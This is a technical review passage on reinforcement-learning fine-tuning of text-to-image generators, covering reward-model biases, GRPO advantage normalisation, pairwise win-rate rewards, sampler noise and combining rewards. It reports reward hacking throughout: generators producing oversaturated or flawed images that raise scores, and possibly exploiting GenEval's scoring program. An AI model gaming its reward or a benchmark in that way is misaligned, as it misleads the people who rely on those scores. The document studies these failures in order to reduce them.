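Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an image's true quality, a bonus for strong colours that all preference models share, and an error specific to this model. Suppose also that the three parts are independent, normally distributed and vary by the same amount. Images that score 3 points above average are then, on average, 1 point better in quality, and the colour bonus and the model's error add 1 point each. A second preference model, used as a check to compute the gold score, has its own independent error. It will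 score these images 2 points above average, because it also rewards the colours. Averaging three such models still gives 2 points, since averaging cancels only the errors they don't share. Once the generator can't improve true quality any further, stronger colours can still raise both the reward and the gold score.

Scorers built on different backbones can make the same mistake. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) found that scorers built on CLIP and on BLIP, including PickScore and ImageReward, give paradoxically low scores to richly detailed images made from prompts that a language model had refined.

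Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that developers use the same reward models to filter training images, train generators, evaluate them and screen their output. A bias can therefore enter at one stage and pass the check at the next. A scorer that rates one image at a time, however accurate, also can't detect that a generator draws the same face for everyone.

### One generator, four rewards

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues studied how different rewards go wrong. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image from a sequence of codes, for three passes over the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps. They tested four rewards in separate runs: HPS, Grounding DINO (an object detector), those two together, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Throughout training, they tracked eight scores, including the ones used as rewards.

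| Reward | What rose | What fell | How the images looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | detector and alignment scores | vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Object detector | detector score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Alignment judge | alignment score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS and detector | both, moderately | none reported | still saturated and unrealistic |

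Hong and colleagues plot the HPS run only up to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. Such a collapse is easy to notice, but the earlier part of the run is more misleading, because the reward was still rising while the images already matched their prompts less well.

Whether a second scorer would have revealed the problem depends on which one it was. In the HPS run, the aesthetic score rose along with the reward, so it would have supported the apparent progress, whereas the detector's score would have been evidence against it. When Hong and colleagues trained a larger Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters on the detector's score, the alignment score rose too. A preference reward is therefore best checked with a test of content, and a test of content with a measure of appearance. But similar scorers don't always rise together. PickScore has much in common with HPS,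 yet it showed no consistent rise in any of the runs.

Malformed objects and bodies appeared under all four rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Adding the detector to HPS didn't remove these faults, because a detector can recognise a racket even when its frame is bent.

### Can the scorers detect a warped racket?

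Hong and colleagues tested nine scorers on their 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, counting a tie as half right:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
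| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, chance alone can move a result about 7 percentage points either way, so DeQA, like HPS, cannot be distinguished from random guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, another model of image quality, did worse than random guessing. Training on the aesthetic score would tend to reward these flaws.

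Some reward models instead often give both images the same score. UnifiedReward, which scores in whole numbers, tied on 92 pairs, but the clean image scored higher in 78% of the other 110. A tie is less harmful in training than a higher score for the flawed image, which pushes the generator towards the flaw.

These results also weaken the evidence that training leaves image quality intact. *Flow-GRPO* measured image quality with the aesthetic score and DeQA, which scored 42% and 51% in this test. DeQA fell sharply in the GenEval run without a KL penalty, so it detects some kinds of damage. But the generator may be drawing more deformed hands even when DeQA stays level.

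### A reward for images without flaws

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, as a remedy. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer whether an image contains artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no", normalized over the answers "yes" and "no".

Hong and colleagues keep the vision-language model's weights fixed and improve the wording of the question it is asked, using about 200 labelled samples. They start with a plain question about unrealistic artifacts and find the images for which the model answers wrongly. A language model then explains the errors and rewrites the question. They keep the versions that lead the vision-language model to assign the highest probability to the correct labels, and repeat the cycle. One of the resulting questions lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction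 to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements.

For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean image 0.23 and the flawed one 0.29, and the alignment judge scored them 0.6 and 1.0. The detector scored both 0.9. Only ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.44 for the flawed one.

The 80% accuracy may be too high. Hong and colleagues do not say whether the samples used for tuning were separate from the 202 test pairs, and the two sets are about the same size. Choosing the best of many question wordings on the test images would inflate the result, although changing a question carries less risk of overfitting than training 7 billion weights.

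The training runs give better evidence. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality:

| Generator | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None (original) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
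| Janus-Pro 1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None (original) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward increased realism in every comparison, including those with the detector and the alignment judge. The aesthetic score fell in the runs whose reward included HPS, a drop Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. When the detector was the only other reward, there was no preference for exaggerated colour to counteract, and the smaller generator's aesthetic score rose from 0.44 to 0.51.

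A generator might also avoid artifacts by drawing emptier scenes. If it had left out things the prompt asked for, consistency with the prompt should have dropped, but it rose slightly or stayed about the same.

Training on HPS alone reduced realism from 0.55 to 0.47 for the larger Janus-Pro generator, as one would expect from the oversaturated images, but raised it from 0.36 to 0.45 for the smaller one. Perhaps the smaller generator started out so poor that even a flawed reward made its images more believable, or perhaps GPT-4o missed some of the flaws. Results on the paper's two other benchmarks are also mostly better with ArtifactReward, but those benchmarks use models as judges too, so they can't show which explanation is right.

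### Training a stronger generator on preference alone

The same problem appears in FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator than Janus-Pro, which is weak by 2026 standards. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a single preference reward, using their Arena reward model in one run and PickScore in another, and the reward kept rising in both. They saved five versions of the generator during each run. Gemini-3.5-flash then compared each version's images with the original generator's for 1,000 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders.

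Quality soon levelled off and then fell. The best version trained on the Arena reward won 50.7% of its comparisons, which is within the margin of error of no improvement over the original, and the best PickScore version won 46.1%. These figures are slightly too high because Ban and colleagues picked the best of the five versions using the same prompts they used to measure the win rates.

Gemini also judged faithfulness to the prompt and overall quality separately. Both generators won fewer than half of the comparisons on faithfulness, and their share of wins kept falling. The Arena version remained competitive on appearance, but at the expense of requested content. A single overall verdict would have hidden this tradeoff. Kao and colleagues show the same tradeoff in one image from a generator trained on HPSv3. The image earned a high reward, but checking it against separate criteria showed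 that it failed on the prompt's details.

A second judge, GPT-5.4, reversed the ranking, with win rates of 41.7% for the Arena version and 51.7% for the PickScore version. The experiment therefore can't show which reward is more robust. But neither reward produced a clear improvement over the original under either judge. When Ban and colleagues repeated the experiment with another strong generator, Ideogram-4, the trained versions won only 27% to 40% of comparisons with the original across the two judges.

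Vision-language judges also make systematic mistakes. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared Gemini's verdicts with a human consensus and sorted the 168 disagreements by cause. Composition and relations between objects accounted for 53%, and borderline visual evidence for another 21%. If a judge confuses which object is in front, it may not detect that a generator has learned to make the same mistake.

### Blind comparison by people

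The most direct way to check a reward meant to predict what people like is to ask people. In a blind comparison, a person sees two images for the same prompt, ideally in random order, without knowing which generator made each.

The Arena website works this way, and Ban and colleagues entered the original FLUX.2-dev and their final version, which they had trained with several rewards. The final version's rating was 69 points higher. On the Elo scale used for such ratings, that corresponds to an expected share of wins of

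$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}} \approx 0.60 .$$

Allowing for the margins of error in both ratings, the range is about 57% to 62%. Gemini had chosen this version over the original in 66.0% of comparisons, and GPT-5.4 in 57.2%. Both results favored the correct version, although Gemini's figure is probably too high. The visitors never voted on the generators trained on a single preference reward, so the evidence that those generators got worse comes only from models' judgements.

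Even blind votes can miss flaws in the images. The Arena reward model was trained on votes from visitors to the same website, so if they tend to overlook a missing object, neither the reward nor the final vote will penalize it. Checking whether an image shows what the prompt describes requires asking people about that separately.

Human tests are also often small. In *GRPO-Guard*, people compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text tasks, and preferred the version trained with the paper's safeguard to the one trained without it. The margin of error with 100 pairs is about 10 percentage points, so a test of this size can detect the large difference reported but not a slight decline. The paper doesn't describe the comparison as blind. It also includes no human comparison for the PickScore run, where one was most needed because the gold score didn't match the visible faults.

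The field has long had such gaps. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that 17 used only automatic measures. Only four disclosed how many ratings each image received.

### What a near-perfect GenEval score means

The program that scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 0.95 on GenEval had also computed its reward during training. If the generator had learned to exploit a fault in that program, the test would count the resulting images as successes too.

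Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, measured how far the program's marks have drifted from human judgement. Three people judged each image from eight generators, and a majority decided whether it matched the prompt. The annotators answered a separate question about image quality, so that an ugly picture wouldn't count as an incorrect one. These are the results for five of the generators:

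| Generator | GenEval's program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The program was about right for the oldest generator, but it increasingly marks correct images as wrong. Its detector has trouble with images unlike ordinary photographs, and its position rule can fail on a suitcase under a table because the outlines of the two objects overlap. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for steering generation, reports a similar problem. GenEval's program rejected 227 of its images, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those correct.

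A generator trained on this program can therefore raise its score just by moving the suitcase far enough out from under the table for their outlines to separate. People scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 7 percentage points higher than the program did. If the Medium version started with a similar gap, most of its rise from 63% to 95% must still come from correcting real errors. Its gains on unfamiliar objects and on another benchmark also suggest that its images improved.

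A score of 0.95 doesn't show that the trained generator follows prompts better than GPT-4o, which scored 0.84. GPT-4o may have lost points for correct images that the scoring program couldn't interpret, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did, while the trained generator was trained to produce images that the program accepts. For a fair comparison, people would need to judge both sets of images. The audit in *EPIC* can't replace this, because it covers only rejected images, and the faults of a generator that exploits the program would be in the accepted ones.

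GenEval's prompts are also short, with at most two kinds of object. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each, such as an object, its colour or its position relative to something else. In the human evaluation, the best generators met about 85% of the individual requirements, but none got more than 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. If a generator meets each requirement independently 85% of the time, it gets a prompt with seven requirements entirely right only 32% of the time. A generator can therefore be almost perfect at drawing four giraffes, or a bench to the left of a bear, and still fail most prompts that combine several such requirements.

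## What happens to noise in the scores when images are compared within a group?

Suppose a reward model gives four images for the same prompt scores of 0.2800, 0.2802, 0.2804 and 0.2806. The gaps may only be noise, such as the model's reaction to a patch of background. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.2803 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.000224, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages, although their gaps are a thousand times larger, so the generator learns as much from the first group as from the second.

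Images in the same group often get very similar scores. CLIP and HPS-v2.1 barely distinguish between images made for the same prompt (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*). In one example, the standard deviation of a group's scores is only 0.0008 (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*).

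The effect of noise depends on how large the scorer's errors are compared with the real differences in quality within a group. A small spread in the scores does no harm by itself, since the scale of the scores doesn't affect the advantages. Suppose the errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the true quality of the images in a group has a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation between score and quality is 0.995, and the order is nearly always right. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.0002, the correlation is about 0.2, and the order is mostly chance. Dividing by the spread of the scores doesn't change the order in either group, but it gives both groups the same influence on the generator.

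### One over the spread

The effect is easy to see in the gradient. Write $\Delta r_i$ for an image's score minus the group mean and $\sigma$ for the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is $\Delta r_i/\sigma$. In the first update after the images are generated, the probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i \frac1T\sum_t \frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac1G\sum_i \Delta r_i\,\frac1T\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)\Big].$$

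Since $\sigma$ is the same for every image and step in the group, it can be factored out of the sums. The smaller the spread, the more the formula magnifies the remaining differences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*.

A group with nearly equal scores produces a full-size update when the update should fade. The differences $\Delta r_i$ shrink together with $\sigma$, so dividing by $\sigma$ keeps the advantages at the same overall size. Their squares always add up to $G$, the number of images in the group, and no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for 8 images. The conclusion that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$ would be true only if the differences stayed the same while $\sigma$ shrank.

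Whether this leads to reward hacking depends on the kind of error. Random errors might raise the score of a bright picture in one group and a dark one in the next, so they largely cancel over thousands of groups and slow training down more than they misdirect it. A bias raises scores for the same feature every time. When the images in a group are about equally good, a reward model's bias towards strong colours may be the only consistent source of difference between their scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then gives that difference as much weight as a real difference in quality.

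The failures in Wang and colleagues' training runs look more like the result of bias than of random error. With HPSv2 as the reward, images from FLUX.1-dev became severely oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160 while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse under HPSv2 to its smaller spread within groups. The size of the spread alone can't explain this, because it cancels out in the advantage. The two reward models also have different biases.

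### Counting wins

*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with the results of comparisons. A judge compares every pair of images in the group and picks the better one. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\big(x^i \succ x^j\big), \qquad A_i = \frac{w_i - \mathrm{mean}(w_1,\dots,w_G)}{\mathrm{std}(w_1,\dots,w_G)} .$$

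The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if image $i$ beat image $j$ and 0 if it lost. Wang and colleagues use UnifiedReward-Think, the judge that writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner. They argue that win rates spread from 0 all the way to 1, so the division no longer magnifies tiny gaps.

But the win rates are also divided by their standard deviation. If a judge ranks four images consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.373, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Switching to win rates would not change the advantages for the four scores at the start.

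Win rates can vary widely within a group even when the images don't differ. Suppose the judge flips a coin for each pair in a group of 8. Every image has 7 comparisons and wins each with a probability of one half, so the variance of its number of wins is 7 × ¼ = 1.75. The standard deviation is 1.32 wins, or 0.19 as a win rate, compared with 0.33 for a perfectly consistent judge. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales the advantages to the same spread in both cases. With pointwise scores, a scorer that gives identical images identical scores produces advantages of zero. A judge that must always name a winner can't do this for 8 images, because the 28 wins can't be divided equally among them.

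Win rates change the spacing between advantages. With scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.310, the ordinary advantages are −0.66, −0.58, −0.50 and 1.73, while win rates give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The best image gets a smaller advantage, which helps if its high score was a mistake. But the third image now becomes more likely instead of less, although it scored only 0.002 above the worst. Apart from this change in spacing, win rates can help only if the judge puts the images in a better order.

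### Does the gain come from the win rates or from the judge?

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with 8 rollouts per prompt, all from the same starting noise. They tested the results on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts. Each prompt has one to five test points, and together they cover ten areas such as style, grammar and lettering. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether an image meets each point, and the overall score is the average of the ten areas' percentages.

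The comparison runs used HPSv2 or UnifiedReward, so *Pref-GRPO* differed from them in both its judge and its use of win rates. Wang and colleagues separated these two differences in another run, which kept UnifiedReward's scores but turned them into win rates by counting how many other images in the group each image outscored.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
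| None (original) | 61.30 | 0.629 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 0.593 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 0.673 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 0.681 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 0.705 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

*Pref-GRPO* scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward's scores. Turning the same scores into win rates accounted for 0.70 of those points, and changing the judge accounted for the other 5.14. On GenEval, the win rates accounted for about a quarter of the gain. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.70 points could be due to chance.

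Wang and colleagues conclude instead that comparison within the group is "the key stabilizing factor", because the drift towards dark images was much weaker in the run that used win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores. They may well be right, since capping outliers can keep a few overrated dark images from dominating the update. But their evidence comes from example images, and in the measured results the choice of judge mattered much more.

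The areas that improved most also suggest that the new judge is better. Lettering rose from 34.4 to 47.1 and logical reasoning from 32.1 to 44.1, while grammar rose by less than a point. A scorer that can't read the text in images can't usefully rank them by their lettering, however its scores are normalised. Unlike UnifiedReward, the new judge takes in two images at once and writes out its reasons, and it has also had more training. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

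Gemini's judgments are uncertain. On 400 test points, they matched the majority of five annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92% of the time. The training prompts also came from the same procedure as the test prompts. But GenEval, which uses neither Gemini nor those prompts, ranks the five versions in the same order.

To test robustness, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the scores with the other rewards. But random reversals are a milder error than a consistent preference for the first image. The number of calls to the judge corresponds to 28 comparisons per group, so it compares each pair in only one order, and such a preference would affect the win rates in a way this test doesn't reproduce.

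The comparisons take less time than one might expect from how many there are. With four graphics processors running the judge in parallel, they took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for UnifiedReward's scores. For groups of 16, the times were 22 and 5 seconds.

### Dividing by something else

If the trouble is that uninformative groups get full weight, a more direct solution is to change the divisor. Sun and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, consider leaving it out:

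$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

If scores are not divided by their own group's standard deviation, each group counts in proportion to its spread. But multiplying every score by a hundred would then multiply every update by a hundred. To avoid this, some methods divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which contains groups for many prompts. *DiffusionNFT* can do something similar by setting its scale $Z$ to the standard deviation of all rewards. *Geo-Align* (2026), a paper on video generation, divides by the largest standard deviation of any group, as the earlier LongCat-Video does, so that groups with a small spread are not magnified.

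Sun and colleagues also raise each difference to a power greater than 1, which they call super-linear advantage shaping:

$$A_i = \mathrm{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

The sign keeps the weights of below-average images negative. With $\gamma = 1$, a difference ten times as large gets a hundred times the weight. The formula comes from changing how the update measures its distance from the old policy. Usually a given change in an image's probability incurs the same penalty whatever the image's advantage. Here the penalty is divided by $|A|^\gamma$, so it is smaller for images with large advantages.

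The following table shows the advantage of the best image in each group, calculated with these formulas for an example batch of two groups from Sun and colleagues. The first group has scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the second has 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369.

| Method | Wide group | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Win rates, if the order is the same | 1.34 | 1.34 |
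| No divisor | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 1.89 | 0.19 |
| Largest standard deviation of any group | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| Batch divisor, then $\gamma = 1$ | 3.57 | 0.04 |

(The batch figures use the spread of the scores after subtracting each group's mean.)

Reducing the influence of a group with a narrow spread of scores is right if the differences are mostly error, but a small spread can also contain good information. Suppose a rule gives 1 to an image with the correct number of giraffes and 0 to any other. If only one of 24 images is correct, the standard deviation is 0.20 and that image gets an advantage of 4.8. If half the images are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each correct image gets an advantage of 1. Dividing by the group's own standard deviation thus gives a rare success on a hard prompt nearly five times the advantage of a success on the easier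 one, while a common divisor would give it only about twice as much. Group-level division is therefore easier to defend for a reliable rule than for a preference model whose errors are as large as the differences between its scores.

The power formula also relies on high scores being trustworthy. Super-linear shaping increases the effect of an outlier, which win rates would limit. If an image scores unusually high because the reward model is biased towards its colours, the shaped advantage amplifies the error.

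Sun and colleagues compared their method with *DanceGRPO*, using a mixture of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP as the reward in both cases:

| Test | Original | *DanceGRPO* | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GenEval, FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts, FLUX.1-dev | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| UniGenBench++, long prompts, FLUX.1-dev | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

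The new method avoided most of the damage that *DanceGRPO* did to FLUX.1-dev, but it improved little on the original generator and did worse on long prompts. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many short prompts. Some damage remained on short prompts, where the score for lettering fell from 37.6 to 28.2 with both methods and the score for style fell from 86.2 to 82.3 with the new one.

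The experiments don't show which change caused the improvement, and the batch divisor alone might account for all of it. Sun and colleagues analyse the removal of the group's divisor only in theory, and they have no run that uses the batch divisor without the power. They also don't report the value of $\gamma$ they used.

### Adding the absolute score

Shao and colleagues worry about the end of training as well, when every image in a group scores about the same and the advantages either magnify trivial gaps or vanish. Their method, VGPO, adds a term that depends on the score itself. With $Q_i$ for the estimated value of an image at a given step, which they build up from scores of predicted final images, the advantage is

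$$A_i = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,Q_i - \mathrm{mean}(Q)}{\mathrm{std}(Q)}, \qquad \alpha = k\cdot \mathrm{std}(Q).$$

(A further factor weights the denoising steps.) Substituting $\alpha$ makes the formula easier to read:

$$A_i = \frac{Q_i - \mathrm{mean}(Q)}{\mathrm{std}(Q)} + k\,Q_i .$$

This adds a multiple of the score to the usual advantage, so the division by the group's spread remains. With the four scores from the start as $Q$ and $k = 1$, the advantages become −1.06, −0.17, 0.73 and 1.62. Each rises by about 0.28, and the gaps between them barely change.

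When all the scores in a group are equal, the first term disappears and every image gets an advantage of $kQ_i$. Shao and colleagues argue that this keeps the generator learning, but adding the same amount to every advantage for a prompt does not change the expected gradient, a standard result that Sun and colleagues also prove. Only the differences in $kQ_i$ between images affect the expected gradient, and their expected effect is to multiply the usual advantages by $1 + k\sigma$. With $k=1$, this increases the advantages by 20% in a group with a spread of 0.2 and by 0.08% in a group with a spread of 0.0008. The term slightly favours informative groups, but it does little to reduce noise or restart a stalled training run.

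The absolute term helped more in experiments than this would suggest. When Shao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text reward without a KL penalty, adding this term alone raised text accuracy from 0.93 to 0.94. It also raised DeQA, which measures image quality, from 3.66 to 3.88, and ImageReward from 0.58 to 0.86, close to the original generator's 0.87. On the GenEval reward, the full method with its step weights scored 0.97, slightly above *Flow-GRPO*. Its DeQA was 3.45, which recovered about half of the quality that *Flow-GRPO* lost without a KL penalty. With the penalty, which already prevented nearly all of that loss, the full method raised DeQA by only 0.04. Shao and colleagues tune $k$, a setting the baseline lacks, separately for each reward.

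### Choosing which images to compare

Instead of changing the formula, a developer can change which images enter it. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Expand and Prune*, observed that many scores in a group lie close to the mean. Those images have advantages near zero and teach the generator little, yet they take as much computation as the rest. Ge and colleagues therefore keep the subset $\mathcal{K}$ of a given size $k$ whose scores have the largest variance:

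$$\mathcal{K}^\star = \arg\max_{|\mathcal{K}|=k}\ \sigma^2(\mathcal{K}).$$

With PickScore as the reward, training on 12 images from the top and bottom of the ranking in each group of 24 gave better results than training on all 24.

Their full method, Pro-GRPO, discards some images before they are finished. It starts 48 images per prompt, each with ten denoising steps. At step 5 it predicts the final picture from each noisy image, scores the predictions and keeps the 24 whose scores vary most. At step 7 it cuts the group to 12, and only these reach the last step and contribute to the update. Because the update takes the most computation, the method used 26% less computation in total than an ordinary group of 24, despite starting twice as many images.

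Pruning the middle of the group can make the order of the remaining images more reliable, because it leaves mostly large gaps between scores. If a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.001 and nothing else is known about two images, their order is right only 56% of the time when their scores differ by 0.0002, but almost always when they differ by 0.005.

Pro-GRPO's pruning helps only if some images really are better than others. If all 48 are equally good, the 12 it keeps are those with the largest scoring errors. Pro-GRPO then computes the advantages using the standard deviation of those 12 scores, so the errors affect the update as much as real differences in quality would. The predictions used for pruning add their own errors, especially early in denoising. In a test with 50 denoising steps, pruning at steps 30 and 40 gave better final scores than pruning at steps 10 and 20.

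On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Pro-GRPO reached a PickScore of 24.01, compared with 23.32 for Flow-GRPO. The aesthetic score, ImageReward and HPS-v2.1 rose too, but these are similar to PickScore and may share its faults. GenEval, which is more independent of PickScore, was 0.696 before training, 0.719 after Flow-GRPO and 0.726 after Pro-GRPO. Pro-GRPO clearly raises the reward faster, but there is much less evidence that it makes the generator less sensitive to the reward model's mistakes.

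Another option is to vary the group size. SuperFlow, a method described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, generates more images for prompts whose scores vary a lot and fewer for the others. It outperformed *Flow-GRPO* by 1.7% to 16%, depending on the measure. Like pruning, it uses high variance as a sign of useful information, but scores also vary a lot when the reward model is unreliable on a prompt.

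### Grain left by the sampler

Some of the noise in the scores comes from the images. The stochastic sampler that GRPO needs can leave some of its added noise in the finished images. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) shows images from this kind of sampler with visible grain, which gets worse as the noise setting increases. Reward models often score such images inaccurately and rank them in the wrong order.

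*Flow-GRPO* defended training on poor images by arguing that only their order matters. Grain would cancel out if it lowered every score in a group by the same amount. But it probably shows more in a clear sky than on a gravel beach, so a reward model may give the image with the sky a lower score because of a fault that the sampler caused.

The grain is there because the stochastic equation is exact only for infinitely small steps. *Precise* (2026), which proposes another sampler, explains that fresh noise changes both the velocity and the correction to it within a step, while the standard method computes them once at the start. The excess appears even with a perfect network and only one possible image. After a step of length $h$ from $t$ to $t' = t-h$, the standard sampler turns the mixture of $x_0$ and $x_1$ into

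$$(1-t')\,x_0 + \Big(t' - \frac{h\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big)x_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;w,$$

where $w$ is fresh noise. The old and fresh noise are independent, so their variances add up, and the total is

$$t'^2 + h^2\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{t} + \frac{\sigma_t^4}{4t^2}\Big).$$

After a step to time $t'$, the noise left in the image should have variance $t'^2$. With *Flow-GRPO*'s noise setting of 0.7, a step from $t=0.5$ to 0.4 leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.415 instead of 0.4, so the next step starts from an image noisier than those the network was trained on at that time. If the sampler also adds noise in a final step from 0.1 to 0, the finished image has noise with a standard deviation of 0.08, when it should have none. Halving the step length cuts the excess variance each step adds at a given time to a quarter, which is consistent with images looking clean at 40 steps but not at 10.

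Coefficients-preserving sampling sets the total directly. At each step the network's prediction implies an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$, and an estimate of the noise, $\hat x_1$. The sampler mixes them again for the next time, and replaces part of the estimated noise with fresh noise:

$$x_{t'} = (1-t')\,\hat x_0 + k_1\,\hat x_1 + k_2\,w, \qquad k_1^2 + k_2^2 = t'^2 .$$

For $t'=0.4$, one choice is $k_1 = 0.32$ and $k_2 = 0.24$, since $k_1^2 + k_2^2 = 0.1024 + 0.0576 = 0.16$. A larger $k_2$ gives more exploration without raising this total. At $t'=0$ both coefficients must be zero, so the last step adds no grain, whatever the noise setting.

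*Precise* criticises this solution for losing some of the uncertainty about the image. Early in sampling, $\hat x_0$ is an average of many possible images, and the estimated noise $\hat x_1$ carries information about which of them the mixture was heading towards. If fresh noise replaces $\hat x_1$ entirely, that information is lost and the next state is the average image plus noise, whereas a correct mixture would contain one particular image plus noise. The amount of noise is right, but the image in the mixture is too blurred and too similar from one rollout to the next. The solution is exact only when a single image is possible, which is nearly true late in sampling but far from true at the start.

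## How are several rewards combined into one training signal?

Developers often use several rewards at once, because a generator trained only on a preference reward may stop following the prompt, and one trained only on an object detector's scores may draw dull pictures. GRPO needs a single advantage for each image, so developers must combine the scores. The simplest way is to add them and normalise the total.

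### Adding the scores first

Suppose a prompt has four images. Each has a preference score from a Bradley–Terry model, which can be any number, and a faithfulness score, which is the share of checklist items the image passes.

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Total | Advantage from the total | Each score normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.48 | −0.89 |
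| B | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.21 | 0.89 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| D | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.26 | 0.00 |

If the scores are added first, D gets the largest advantage even though it fails 60% of its checklist, and training makes B less likely even though it passes everything. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 0.22 for the faithfulness scores, so preference has five times the influence despite both having a nominal weight of 1.

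Multiplying the faithfulness score by a fixed weight, such as five, can't keep the rewards balanced, because their spreads differ from prompt to prompt and shift during training. *PaCo-RL* (2025), which trains generators to produce sets of consistent images, describes how one reward can dominate the sum in this way and lead to poor results. It uses a logarithm to compress the rewards that fluctuate most.

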